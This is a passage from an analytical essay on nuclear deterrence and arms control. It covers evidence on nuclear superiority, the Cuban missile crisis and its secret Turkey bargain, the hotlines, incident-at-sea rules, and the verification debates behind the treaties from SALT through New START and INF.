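They also questioned individual cases. Kroenig's data list France as having no nuclear weapons during the Berlin crisis of 1961. He treats the Soviet Union as the winner of its 1969 border conflict with China, though most scholars call it a stalemate, and he treats the Korean War as a stalemate for the Soviet Union, though the database he used lists it as a Soviet victory. It isn't clear whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal in 1999 and 2001. Giving the whole set of revisions just a 5 per cent chance of being correct makes Kroenig's result statistically insignificant, even at the looser threshold of 0.10.

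The argument depends on a few cases. The percentages above correspond to 14 victories out of 26 for superior states and 4 out of 26 for inferior ones. Recoding only the border conflict, the Taiwan crisis and Korea as the critics propose changes the totals to 12 and 5, or 46 per cent and 19 per cent. Superior states still win more often, but changing three historical judgements reduces the gap by about a third. With only 26 crises, a result that fails a significance test is not evidence that the effect is zero.

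More data of the same kind might not help, because states with larger nuclear arsenals usually have larger conventional forces too. In Kroenig's data, conventional superiority predicts nuclear superiority in all but two observations. No democracy in the historical record was stronger than its rival in conventional forces but weaker in nuclear ones, so any estimate of how much nuclear superiority contributed relies on the statistical model rather than on comparable cases.

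Higgins and colleagues found a steadier relationship between winning crises and having an assured second-strike capability. It was statistically significant in all but two of the versions they tried, and narrowly missed significance in those two. This would be consistent with McNamara's view that a survivable force matters more than a bigger one. But they warn against relying on this result because it comes from the same 26 crises.

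If superiority frightens opponents, they should start fewer crises against superior states. Kyungwon Suh, in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, did not find this pattern under several measures of the nuclear balance. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), think the conflicting results are unsurprising because crises differ in how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control escalation. Superiority may therefore matter in some kinds of crisis and not in others. That seems right, as far as anyone can tell from so few cases, and it makes an average across all crises less useful to a president facing a particular one.

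Kroenig's evidence is good enough to reject the claim that nuclear superiority is worthless. It is weaker support for a large build-up, because a list of crisis outcomes doesn't include what the rival builds afterwards. In McNamara's calculation, the rival's response cancelled the benefit.

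## The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements that followed it

Believers in superior force often cite the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and much stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Believers in cooperation also cite the crisis, because a secret bargain helped end it and because it led both governments to make agreements meant to prevent an accidental war.

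An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and partly to make up for a shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Kennedy and a small group of advisers, soon known as the ExComm, spent six days deciding how to get rid of the missiles.

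### Air strike or blockade

On 21 October, General Walter Sweeney explained the proposed air attack to Kennedy. About 100 flights would suppress the air defences and about 250 would hit the launchers, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Destroying the Soviet fighters and bombers too would bring the total to 500. Sweeney, McNamara and Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all expected the first strike to lead to more strikes and then an invasion, which could begin within seven days.

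Kennedy's military advisers couldn't promise that an air strike would destroy all the Soviet missiles in Cuba. American intelligence thought there were about 48 on the island and had found about 30. General Maxwell Taylor said the best he could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles, or about 27. That would leave about 21, including 18 that nobody had found. The CIA estimated that only 8 to 12 missiles were operational, but a single one could have destroyed an American city.

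The CIA's director, John McCone, came late to the meeting and wrote his own account of it, *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*. He gave the 90 per cent figure in a sentence about whether the strike would destroy *all* the missiles, so someone who read only his account could have thought complete success was very likely. But if each of the 30 known missiles had an independent 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 30 was about 4 per cent.

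The officers still had serious arguments for striking at once. A warning would let the Soviet crews hide their missiles, and delay would let them finish more launchers. The Joint Chiefs' strategic advisers judged on 17 October that Moscow would not start a general war over Cuba, because it couldn't launch a successful surprise attack and had no vital interests there. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* includes their paper and an estimate that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties in its first ten days without any nuclear explosions.

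Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, opposed a surprise strike. He compared it to Pearl Harbor and thought the Soviet response might end in general nuclear war. The president chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and kept the strike in reserve. He was also open to a trade from early on. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, from 21 October, record that he was willing to consider a United Nations resolution for the removal of missiles from Cuba and of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy.

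Delay did have the cost that the officers feared. By 27 October, Soviet crews could fire from all 24 of their launchers.

### What Washington did not know

American planners assumed that the long-range missiles had nuclear warheads. They did not know about another 98 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which the National Security Archive (2013) traced through Soviet military documents. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve for Luna battlefield rockets and six for bombers. American analysts photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October but discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads for it were on the island. They mistook the cruise missiles, some of them 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo, for ordinary coastal defences. McNamara learned about the short-range warheads at a conference in Havana thirty years later.

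Soviet commanders in Cuba could physically fire these weapons on their own, but historians dispute whether they had permission. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, gave them oral permission to fire if the Americans landed. Malinovsky left a written order to the same effect unsigned, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. The Archive infers from the ban that the commanders had expected to fire, and concludes that they very probably would have fired on an invasion force. That conclusion seems a little too confident, since they might have obeyed the ban.

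On the night of 22 October, Khrushchev and his colleagues in Moscow discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne assault on Cuba while holding back the long-range missiles, according to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol*. Malinovsky advised them to wait, to avoid giving the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons. On 2 November, Taylor told Kennedy that if the defenders used nuclear weapons, American forces would answer "at once in overwhelming nuclear force".

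An invasion of Cuba could have become a nuclear war on its first day. The people recommending it had hardly considered this, because they worked from photographs that didn't show the warheads. Any plan for a disarming strike has this weakness, since a weapon nobody has found is missing both from the target list and from the estimate of what the enemy can do after the strike.

The Americans also didn't know that the Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships and aircraft forced one submarine, B-59, to the surface, partly by dropping practice depth charges as a signal. It came up at night with exhausted batteries. Aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired their cannon nearby. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had begun.

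According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and nobody passed the order to the torpedo officer.

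Arkhipov's only known public account, given in 1997 and published by the National Security Archive (2022), is oddly evasive. He described the dive and the use of weapons as something that *could* have happened, and left out his own part. The men who said that Savitsky gave the order hadn't witnessed the exchange on the tower. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the popular story, in which Arkhipov vetoes a nuclear launch. It is fairly safe to say that a frightened officer with a nuclear weapon misread a signal, at a time when neither government wanted a war.

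### The bargain over Turkey

On 26 October Khrushchev implied in a private letter that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter, which reached Washington the next morning, he also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That afternoon a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, and the Joint Chiefs again proposed air strikes and an invasion.

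Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter and secretly agreed to those of the second. He sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the cable Dobrynin sent home that night, reprinted by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy said that the United States might in the extreme case bomb the missile bases, that Moscow would then undoubtedly strike back somewhere in Europe, and that millions of Americans and Russians would die in the war. He called his demand for an answer the next day "a request, and not an ultimatum". He said the Jupiters could leave Turkey in four or five months if the Soviet side kept quiet about it.

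Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. Two days later, Dobrynin reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy had confirmed the understanding on Turkey. American officials denied for decades that there had been a deal. Robert Kennedy's memoir also contained a denial, because Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, had edited the deal out of the diaries it was based on. Sorensen admitted this at a conference in Moscow in 1989.

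The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about a month late. The United States also removed its Jupiters from Italy, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous, and sent Polaris submarines to the Mediterranean to replace them. The historian Philip Nash, quoted by the National Security Archive (2023), calls the exchange the "first arms reduction agreement" of the Cold War. He has a point, since both sides dismantled missiles that were in service. But the United States could spare the Jupiters, which were obsolete and easy to destroy. Replacing them with modern submarines that were harder to destroy probably improved crisis stability.

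The settlement was incomplete. The United States kept the blockade in place until 20 November because of disputes over inspection and the Soviet bombers in Cuba, according to the Cold War International History Project, which publishes papers from communist archives. The settlement also didn't cover the 98 tactical warheads, because the Americans didn't know about them and so hadn't asked for their removal.

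Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana, first planned to hand the Soviet tactical nuclear warheads over to the Cubans after training. He told Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find them practically impossible to locate. But Castro ordered his gunners to fire at American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. Mikoyan decided that Castro was too risky an ally to trust with the warheads, and the Soviets shipped them out on 1 December. If they had stayed, no agreement with Washington would have led to their discovery.

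### Did superiority make Khrushchev yield?

The Soviet documents support part of the argument for superior force. Notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive show that on 25 October Khrushchev told his colleagues the missiles might have to be removed. He proposed exchanging them for an American promise not to attack Cuba, and everyone agreed. So he was ready to retreat before he had any assurance about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Robert Kennedy offered on 27 October.

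Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali write in their 1997 history *"One Hell of a Gamble"* that Khrushchev had already decided to accept Kennedy's public terms when Dobrynin's report of the secret concession on Turkey reached the meeting on 28 October. If they are right, the concession made the retreat easier to bear but did not cause it.

Khrushchev also told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October that "we were truly on the verge of war". The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that he blamed his haste on the American threat to invade. The summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* points out that other communists were accusing him of surrender, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. Still, his account is consistent with what he had said in private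 five days earlier.

All of this is evidence that military pressure mattered. It is much weaker evidence for *nuclear* superiority. Khrushchev's stated reason on 25 October was that if the Soviet side fired, the Americans would fire too. He added that he could strike the United States from Soviet territory anyway. A leader with an equal arsenal could have said the same. (The notes are short, though, and he may not have wanted to dwell on his own weakness in front of colleagues.)

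Having more weapons didn't make Kennedy feel safe either. In July 1961 he had heard a briefing, published in part by the National Security Archive (2014), on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1963 that was estimated to kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright. Nuclear superiority may have helped keep Khrushchev from retaliating elsewhere, such as in Berlin, and the Joint Chiefs' advisers relied on a similar argument. But it hadn't stopped him from sending the missiles to Cuba, and was one of his reasons for doing so.

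Local conventional superiority explains more. Almost 43,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, behind a blockade, while the United States could start landing an army within a week. The threat to invade was believable because an invasion didn't seem to require a decision to start a nuclear war, although, as it turns out, it might have started one. Kennedy's threat was useful only as long as he didn't have to act on it, and he made an invasion less likely by promising not to invade and offering to remove American missiles from Turkey.

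The secrecy distorted what people learned from the crisis, because for years the public story was that Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev gave in. Soviet officials also drew a lesson about superiority. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet missile build-up that followed had begun before the crisis, but humiliation probably made it harder for those who wanted to slow it.

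### The hotline

Communication during the crisis had been dangerously slow. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about half a day to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House, and his second letter arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. Dobrynin later recalled that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance of Kennedy's terms because that was faster than sending it through diplomatic channels.

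In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones, using a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Text was slower than speech, but it gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of an interpreter's mistake.

Washington and Moscow both used the hotline during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards that part of the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was intervening in the war. A hotline can solve this sort of problem because Johnson's intentions really were limited and he only needed to make them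 known.

The United States used the hotline again during the 1973 war in the Middle East, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal on strategy, but the outcome was worse this time. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested that he might send troops to the region unilaterally, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces. The hotline couldn't remove the conflict of interest between the two governments. Its effect is hard to judge, since by then they were also using other channels.

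### Tests, ships and risk reduction centres

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, agreeing not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on verification. Aircraft and ground stations could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev offered three.

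The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and its three original parties have never resumed testing in the atmosphere. But it did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs a vigorous underground testing programme to get their support, and the superpowers went on to explode hundreds of weapons below ground. The physicist Edward Teller argued against the treaty before the Senate, saying it would hold back work on missile defence. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

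The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more ordinary danger, American and Soviet warships shadowing each other at close range. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles, or shining searchlights into the bridge of a passing ship. It also barred pilots from mock attacks and stunts over ships. The navies promised three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas and met every year to review complaints.

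These rules would probably have prohibited much of what blinded Savitsky on the tower of B-59, but they offered little help to a submerged submarine. Their effect is hard to measure because what counts as an incident depends on who reports it. There is better evidence in the fact that the officers kept talking through most of the hostility of the early 1980s. Naval officers had their own reasons to keep the agreement, since their ships were the ones at risk of colliding. The agreement didn't restrain a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

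In 1987 the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so that leaders don't have to get involved. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. War on the Rocks reports that President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The interference was deliberate, so better communication could hardly fix the problem.

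### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. For hours, no Chinese official would take American diplomats' calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China refused the American defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart.

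A refusal like this may be deliberate. Chinese officials have tended to see crisis hotlines as a kind of insurance that might encourage American forces operating close to China to take more risks. This has some logic, since an American commander who expects a phone call to clear up any accident may fly closer. Chinese officials may also be afraid to speak before the party leadership has decided what to say. Neither problem is technical, so the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to form in September 2026 could run into both.

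Russia's conduct in Europe is a worse failure because a working system existed. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 began a series of agreements on military openness. The latest, the Vienna Document of 2011, commits its members to exchange information about their armed forces and to explain unusual activity. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops gathering near its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the data, which it could do easily because such measures are voluntary.

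War on the Rocks argues that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression but can give early warning of it, because states notice when one of them departs from the usual behaviour. Russia's silence in 2022 did give Ukraine some warning, but by then there was very little time left to act on it.

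## Treaty limits on missiles, from 1972 to the end of New START

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union began signing treaties that set binding limits on their missiles and gave each side ways to check on the other. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

| Agreement | Years in force | Limit | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | Satellites |
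| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Freeze on missile launchers | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, inspections until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads each | Satellites, data, inspections |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites, data, inspections |

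### How a verified limit works

The first benefit of a cap is that it helps each side plan. A missile force takes years to build, so planners must guess how many missiles the rival will have when their own force is ready. If the guesses run from 1,000 to 2,000, a cautious planner prepares for 2,000, and so does the rival's planner. If both trust that a cap of 1,200 will hold, neither has to prepare for 2,000.

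Each side needs a way to check that the other is keeping to the cap before it will trust the agreement. Under New START, the two governments exchanged data twice a year on the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and notified each other when they moved or scrapped one. A government could lie in these declarations, but they gave the other side specific claims to check. A missile found at an undeclared base would be a violation even if nobody had counted the other missiles.

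The parties verified compliance mostly by satellite. From 1972 onwards they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellites can count silos and submarines but can't see how many warheads a missile carries, so checking that required inspectors. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened its front end and showed them the warheads under covers, so that they could count the warheads without seeing the design.

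A few inspections can police a large force because the host doesn't know which missiles the inspectors will choose. If inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, and the host has put extra warheads on a tenth of its force, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent in a year and 96 per cent over three years. If the host cheats on only one missile in a hundred, the chance is under 10 per cent a year. Inspectors will therefore often miss a small violation, but it would hardly change what several hundred missiles can do.

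The treaties also created commissions where officials could raise suspicious findings in private. Many such findings have an innocent explanation, but without a place to ask about them, each side would include them all in its worst-case estimate of the other.

### The treaties of 1972 and the missiles with many warheads

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Each side could keep 100 interceptors at each of two sites, which the two countries reduced to one site in 1974. The reasoning, close to McNamara's argument against damage limitation, was that if neither side defends its cities, neither needs more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The United States closed its North Dakota site in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow.

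On the same day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the number each side had or was building. For land-based missiles, that meant 1,054 American launchers and 1,618 Soviet ones. The agreement did not cover bombers or warheads.

Leaving out warheads was the serious omission, because both sides were learning to put several on one missile and send each to a different target. The United States had deployed its first such missile in 1970. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, so two warheads have a 96 per cent chance. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 can aim two at each of 500 silos and destroy 480. The victim has 520 missiles left and the attacker has none. If every missile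 carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 200 missiles, destroy 960, and still have 800 against the victim's 40. Neither superpower could actually have disarmed the other this way, because both also had missiles on submarines, but multiple warheads gave each side a reason to fire its land-based missiles first, which is bad for crisis stability.

In 1970 the negotiators discussed banning missiles with multiple warheads. The Americans proposed a ban that covered testing and required on-site inspections, and the Soviets proposed one that allowed testing and required no inspections. Each proposal favoured the side that made it, because the American one would have stopped testing while the United States was well ahead, and the Soviet one would have let the Soviets catch up. Neither government pushed hard for a compromise, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief adviser on the talks, later said he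 wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the number of Soviet ones roughly tripled. A second treaty, SALT II, would have capped the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both sides more or less observed its limits until 1986.

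The political scientist Brendan Green thinks this outcome suited Washington. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), he argues that American officials never fully accepted that the nuclear stalemate was permanent. They expected to do badly in a contest of numbers, since Congress was reluctant to pay for more missiles and the Soviet Union was digging silos quickly. But they expected to do well on quality, because American missiles were more accurate and the Navy was good at finding Soviet submarines. A limit on numbers therefore shifted the rivalry toward quality, where the United States was stronger. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the ABM Treaty.

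If Green is right, SALT doesn't prove that the superpowers had given up seeking an edge. This weakens the case for cooperation less than it seems to, because cooperative security requires only that both sides prefer the deal to having none, whatever their intentions. The bigger problem is that SALT limited the number of launchers while each one became more dangerous. In the late 1970s both countries built accurate missiles with many warheads, which threatened the other side's silos, and by 1980 American politicians were alarmed about the vulnerability of their own.

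The ABM Treaty has a better record. For thirty years neither side built a nationwide defence. The United States withdrew in 2002, mainly to defend itself against smaller states such as North Korea. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defence. He had other reasons to want them, but McNamara had predicted that missile defence would provoke this kind of reaction.

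### Why arms control is rare

One explanation for why these agreements covered so little, given in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), is that inspections able to catch cheating may also reveal how to win a war against the inspected state. A visit to a base to look for banned weapons, for example, can show where the base is weak. A deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and also safe for the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection is both. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that states cheat, incomplete because a state that fears cheating can ask for inspections, and a state that intends to comply could let the inspectors in.

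Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If we leave out the discount for future payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold when

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Here k is the cost of a secret effort to arm, λ is the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, compared with being caught and punished. S is the total that both states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is therefore the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if the watching state detects the effort, which happens with probability τ, or if the effort succeeds and the weapon becomes known.

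With invented numbers, let λ be 0.1, G be 50, k be 1 and S be 10. The condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the watching state must have at least a one-in-three chance of noticing. If satellites alone give it a 40 per cent chance, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If satellites give it only a 10 per cent chance, the states need inspectors to make up the difference, and the deal fails if what the inspectors learn makes attacking more attractive than complying.

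The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but not aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused general inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 and the similar SALT freeze succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. (Khrushchev's fall and the Soviet catch-up in missiles also happened in between, so satellites can't be the whole reason.)

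Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their examples. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question officials from the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. He obstructed the visits, and the US government took this as a sign that he had something to hide.

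### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the clearest case of two rivals solving this problem. It covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape detection by satellites. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman show that American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

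In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed permanent monitoring at a single production plant. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk in the Urals, would keep making a permitted missile, so the Americans developed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were using secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still conceal some violations.

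By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction and could make short-notice visits to declared sites for another ten years. Many of these missiles were modern and in service, which makes the treaty much stronger evidence for cooperation than the withdrawal of the obsolete Jupiters from Turkey. However, the treaty let both sides keep the nuclear warheads, which they could remove before crushing or burning the missiles.

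Moscow accepted inspections when Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership decided that it had less to fear from them, so the theory must also explain why leaders change their minds. Vaynman's later book may do this. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it explains how changes of leader and domestic unrest can make arms control possible.

### Reagan's build-up, Able Archer and Gorbachev

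People who believe in "peace through strength" explain the INF Treaty differently, and their account has much in its favour. Without deploying missiles in Western Europe, NATO would have had little to trade. In 1979 it decided to place 572 American missiles there to match the new Soviet SS-20, and to offer talks at the same time. Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles. Moscow refused, apparently hoping that large protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without Soviet concessions. The American missiles arrived in November 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed and destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

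The Soviet Union responded immediately by walking out of the talks in November 1983. The same month, there was a dangerous scare during Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November in which NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been collecting possible signs of a surprise attack for two years, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw reports of unusual activity and advised against raising the alert of Western forces in response.

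A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990, in a report that stayed secret until 2015, that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing from Soviet-bloc archives that the leaders in Moscow did not expect an attack and that later writers have exaggerated the scare. Because the aircraft alert is well documented but the Kremlin's thinking is not, Able Archer is better evidence that each side could badly misread the other than that war nearly broke out.

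Its effect on Reagan is easier to trace. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of an attack that he ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests shared by ordinary Russians and Americans, though the coming election may also have been a reason for it. He didn't cancel any major weapons programme. He combined reassurance with force, although people on each side of the debate tend to remember only one of the two.

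Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. That November, he and Reagan declared in Geneva that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik in October 1986, they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that they failed to agree because of Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to that programme. He wanted to spend less on the military, and some of his advisers already had ideas similar to those of Palme's commission.

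The INF Treaty probably came about because the deployment of American missiles in Europe gave NATO something to bargain with, and Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader willing to make concessions for their removal. Pressure alone doesn't explain the treaty, because the missiles were already there under his two predecessors, who conceded nothing. Gorbachev's outlook alone doesn't explain it well either, because he still wanted the missiles gone and gave things up to have them removed. The claim that Reagan's spending bankrupted the Soviet Union is weaker than both explanations, since American intelligence estimates show Soviet military spending growing slowly in the early 1980s, without a jump to match Reagan's.

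### What reduced the stockpiles

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that it had fallen 83 per cent, to 12,187, by the beginning of 2026 in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that the Federation of American Scientists updates regularly. They point out that the great majority of the cuts took place in the 1990s, before New START existed, though officials like to attribute the fall to arms control agreements.

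None of the missile treaties that took effect required anyone to destroy a warhead. START I, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in 1991, limited missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them, but warheads taken off missiles could be stored. Both governments dismantled warheads voluntarily. The American stockpile had already fallen from about 31,000 in 1967 to about 23,000 in 1986, with no treaty on warhead numbers. The end of the Cold War then removed most of the reasons for keeping so many, the Soviet economy collapsed, and the two presidents made large reciprocal cuts in 1991 without verification.

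The treaties still deserve some credit. Under START I, both countries cut up bombers and blew up silos, which made a later build-up slow and expensive. Each could also retire weapons without worrying much that the other was secretly keeping more in the field. Relations were improving at the same time, so it is hard to say how many of the cuts would have happened anyway. This selection problem makes treaties look more effective than they are.

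New START is a better test because relations got worse while it was in force. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United States imposed sanctions. Both countries still met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, and they kept inspecting each other's bases until the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices. The arrangement survived the serious quarrel over Crimea but not the one over Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

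Most of the recent growth in arsenals has been outside the treaty's scope. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of warheads available to the world's armed forces rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, to about 9,745. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and it expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

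### Cheating

The worst treaty violation of the period was the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and helped to develop anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

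The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, because it thought they added little to its nuclear force. It therefore lost less from Soviet cheating than it might have. But a large and horrible Soviet programme ran for nearly twenty years under a complete ban, and the ban may have made Western governments slower to look for it. Some former Soviet participants said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but laboratories are hard to inspect for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant look alike, and a visitor can steal commercial secrets from either.

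American satellites detected a Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty in 1983, when they found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help direct a missile defence. The Soviet government called the radar a space-tracking station, and it took a new leadership to admit the violation, in 1989, and then tear the radar down.

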